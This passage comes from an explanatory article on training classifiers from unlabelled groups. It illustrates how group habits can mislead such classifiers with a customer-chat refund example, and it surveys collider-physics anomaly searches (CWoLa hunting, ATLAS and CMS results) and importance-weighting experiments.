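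The refund company would have trouble copying this, because someone who can list the qualities that make a chat compliant already knows the rule. The unrelated questions may also work poorly for prohibitions. If a customer asks about opening hours, a good explanation of refund policy is useless, but offering money without an identity check still breaks the rule. Scoring the two replies equally would teach the program to ignore the violation.

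Rewriting can also remove violations by accident. A polite rewriter might turn "I'll refund you now" into "I'll refund you once I've checked your details". If it does this to a fifth of the violations in both teams, the rates fall to 24% and 8%, and the comparison still works, though the gap is smaller. But if it removes violations from casual chats more often than from formal ones, it introduces a new difference between the teams.

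### Labelling the chats that separate habit from rule

A few labels help most if the company uses them on chats that contain either the suspected habit or the suspected violation, but not both. In the refund example, these are chats with only the greeting and chats with only the marker. The group classifier ranks the greeting-only chats higher. If a reviewer reads 20 of each, about 2 of the greeting-only chats and 14 of the marker-only chats will be violations, which shows that the ranking is wrong. A random sample of 40 chats would contain only about three with the marker alone.

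The company can look for such chats without a complete list of habits. It can train one classifier on the original chats and another on matched or rewritten ones, then label the chats whose two scores differ most. It can also read team A's least suspicious chats and team B's most suspicious ones. Srivastava and colleagues selected training examples in a similar way, keeping the new pairs for which an ordinary reward model's predictions were uncertain or wrong.

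The labels should come from both teams. *Beyond Discrepancy* (2024) gives an example in which two features predict the label equally well in one dataset but give different predictions in another. Unlabelled items from the second dataset can reveal that the features disagree, but not which one still predicts the label. Similarly, if all the labels came from a team in which every violation also contained "Hey there", the company could not tell from the other team's unlabelled items whether "Hey there" still predicted a violation.

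A sample chosen this way is not representative, so to estimate a team's violation rate from it, the company would have to record each chat's probability of selection and weight the labels accordingly.

### How particle physicists deal with group habits

Physicists have searched real collider data by comparing groups since at least 2020. The basic method, called *CWoLa hunting* after "classification without labels", uses the comparison described earlier between collisions near a guessed mass and collisions in the *sidebands*, the ranges just below and above it. Physicists then keep the collisions with the highest classifier scores, check whether an unusual number lie near the guessed mass, and repeat the process at the next mass (*Extending the Bump Hunt with Machine Learning*, 2019).

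Because mass defines the groups, any other feature that changes with mass is a group habit. Such a feature can stop the classifier from finding the particle, as Das and colleagues found with the angle between jets. It can also create a false surplus if the classifier keeps ordinary collisions just because they seem to have the right mass.

The simplest solution is to use few features. In *Dijet resonance search with weak supervision* (2020), the ATLAS Collaboration at the Large Hadron Collider gave its classifier only the masses of the two jets. The sidebands also offer some protection because they lie on both sides of the signal region. If a feature rises steadily with mass, the classifier favours one sideband over the other but doesn't create a bump in the middle. A company could get similar protection by comparing one team with two others, if the team used greetings at a rate midway between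 theirs but its violation rate was clearly higher or lower than both.

Another solution is to weight one group so that it matches the other. In *Model-agnostic search for dijet resonances with anomalous jet substructure in proton-proton collisions* (2024), the CMS Collaboration weighted the sideband jets so that their momentum across the beam had the same distribution as that of jets near the guessed mass. This reduced the link between the classifier's score and the mass.

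Physicists can simulate collisions that contain no new particle. *Simulation-Assisted Decorrelation for Resonant Anomaly Detection* (2020) penalises the classifier if it can tell the two mass ranges apart in these simulations. The signal rate is zero in both simulated groups, so the penalty removes group habits without directly penalising the signal. According to *Null Hypothesis Test for Anomaly Detection* (2022), a simulation used only to remove habits can be much less precise than one that physicists compare directly with real data.

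The refund company could do this with chats it knows to be compliant, which are easy to find because most chats comply. To get 100 from each team, it would have to read about 143 of A's chats and 111 of B's. Penalising the program for telling which team a compliant chat came from targets the differences between the teams' compliant chats. Those differences have four times the weight of the rule in the overall difference between the teams. The penalty does not address differences in how the teams break the rule.

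Several newer methods estimate what ordinary collisions near the guessed mass should look like, and compare the real collisions there with that estimate. In *Weakly supervised anomaly detection for resonant new physics* (2025), the ATLAS Collaboration used two of them. SALAD learns in the sidebands how to reweight simulated collisions so that they resemble real ones, and applies the same reweighting near the guessed mass. CURTAINs learns in the sidebands how features change with mass, and adjusts the sideband collisions to look as though they had the guessed mass, without using simulated collisions. Both assume that ordinary collisions change smoothly with mass. The two methods allowed ATLAS to add features describing the jets' internal structure, which it had left out in 2020.

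Benne and colleagues also erase group identity, but the groups are the lower and upper sidebands. Both contain almost only ordinary collisions, so there is hardly any rate gap between them to lose. With features that depended only weakly on mass, this method greatly reduced the false surplus in CWoLa hunting without making the particle harder to find. When they added the angle, the method failed to remove the surplus. A version that penalised the network for retaining information about the exact mass removed it in five of ten runs.

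When the penalty was too strong, some networks couldn't find the particle at all. Benne and colleagues chose the penalty's strength partly by checking how well the networks found a particle the researchers had added, which isn't possible in a search for something unknown.

None of the searches has found a new particle. ATLAS tested its method on data that should show no surplus. The method failed in the lowest of eight mass ranges, where jet masses were related to the total mass differently, so ATLAS excluded that range. In the other seven, the largest surplus was 1.26 standard deviations. CMS used five methods, three of them based on comparing groups, and its largest surplus was 2.9 standard deviations, according to Vami (2026), in *Model-independent searches and anomaly detection at the CMS experiment*. Both surpluses are well below the five standard deviations needed for a discovery.

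A search that finds nothing doesn't show whether the method would have found something if it were there. CMS therefore also looked for the top quark, a known particle, in real, unlabeled data. The group comparison found it with a significance of more than ten standard deviations. The physicists could also work out the particle's mass and how it decays by examining which features most influenced the score. A company could likewise test its method on a rule it already knows before using it to discover an unknown one.

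### Importance weighting

Kumagai and colleagues address a different problem, which is that the chats a company trains on may differ from those it later checks. Suppose the company has many chats from last year and only a few from this year, when agents began offering vouchers. *Importance weighting* gives an old chat more influence on training if chats like it have become more common, and less if they have become rarer.

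The right weight also depends on whether the chat is a violation, because violations and compliant chats may have changed in different ways. The company doesn't know which chats are violations, so the method calculates two weights for each chat, one assuming it is a violation and one assuming it is compliant. It estimates the weights from two unlabelled groups from each year, using the same positive and negative terms as ordinary UU learning. It also caps the weights so that a few chats don't dominate.

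In the tests, the old groups had 2,500 items each and the new ones between 50 and 150. The table shows average accuracy on new items for some of the tests.

| Data | What changed | Weighted | Both years, unweighted | Old groups only | New groups only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | The range of items | 82.9% | 82.8% | 82.6% | 69.3% |
| Photographs | How items relate to classes | 71.3% | 70.8% | 66.7% | 68.6% |
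| Handwritten digits | How items relate to classes | 72.1% | 69.2% | 54.1% | 73.3% |
| Diabetes survey | Respondents' race | 70.9% | 71.2% | 71.2% | 63.0% |

Weighting helped in some tests, but not when the old diabetes data came from white non-Hispanic respondents and the new data from everyone else. Another method, which trained the network to represent old and new items similarly, often did about as well as weighting. Kumagai and colleagues used the same pair of violation rates in both periods, so making the representations similar didn't erase a rate gap.

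Importance weighting corrects a shift between training and use, but it still assumes that the two groups share their class-conditionals within each period. If team A writes "Hey there" more often than team B in both years, the method cannot identify the greeting as irrelevant and may treat it as a sign of violations in both.

Kumagai and colleagues also replaced the new unlabelled groups with smaller sets of labelled items, 10 to 100 per class. Accuracy in the handwritten-digit test above rose from 72.1% to 80.8%. A company that did this should take half of its violations and half of its compliant chats from each team. In a random sample, three quarters of the violations would come from team A, so "Hey there" would still be more common in violations than in compliant chats.
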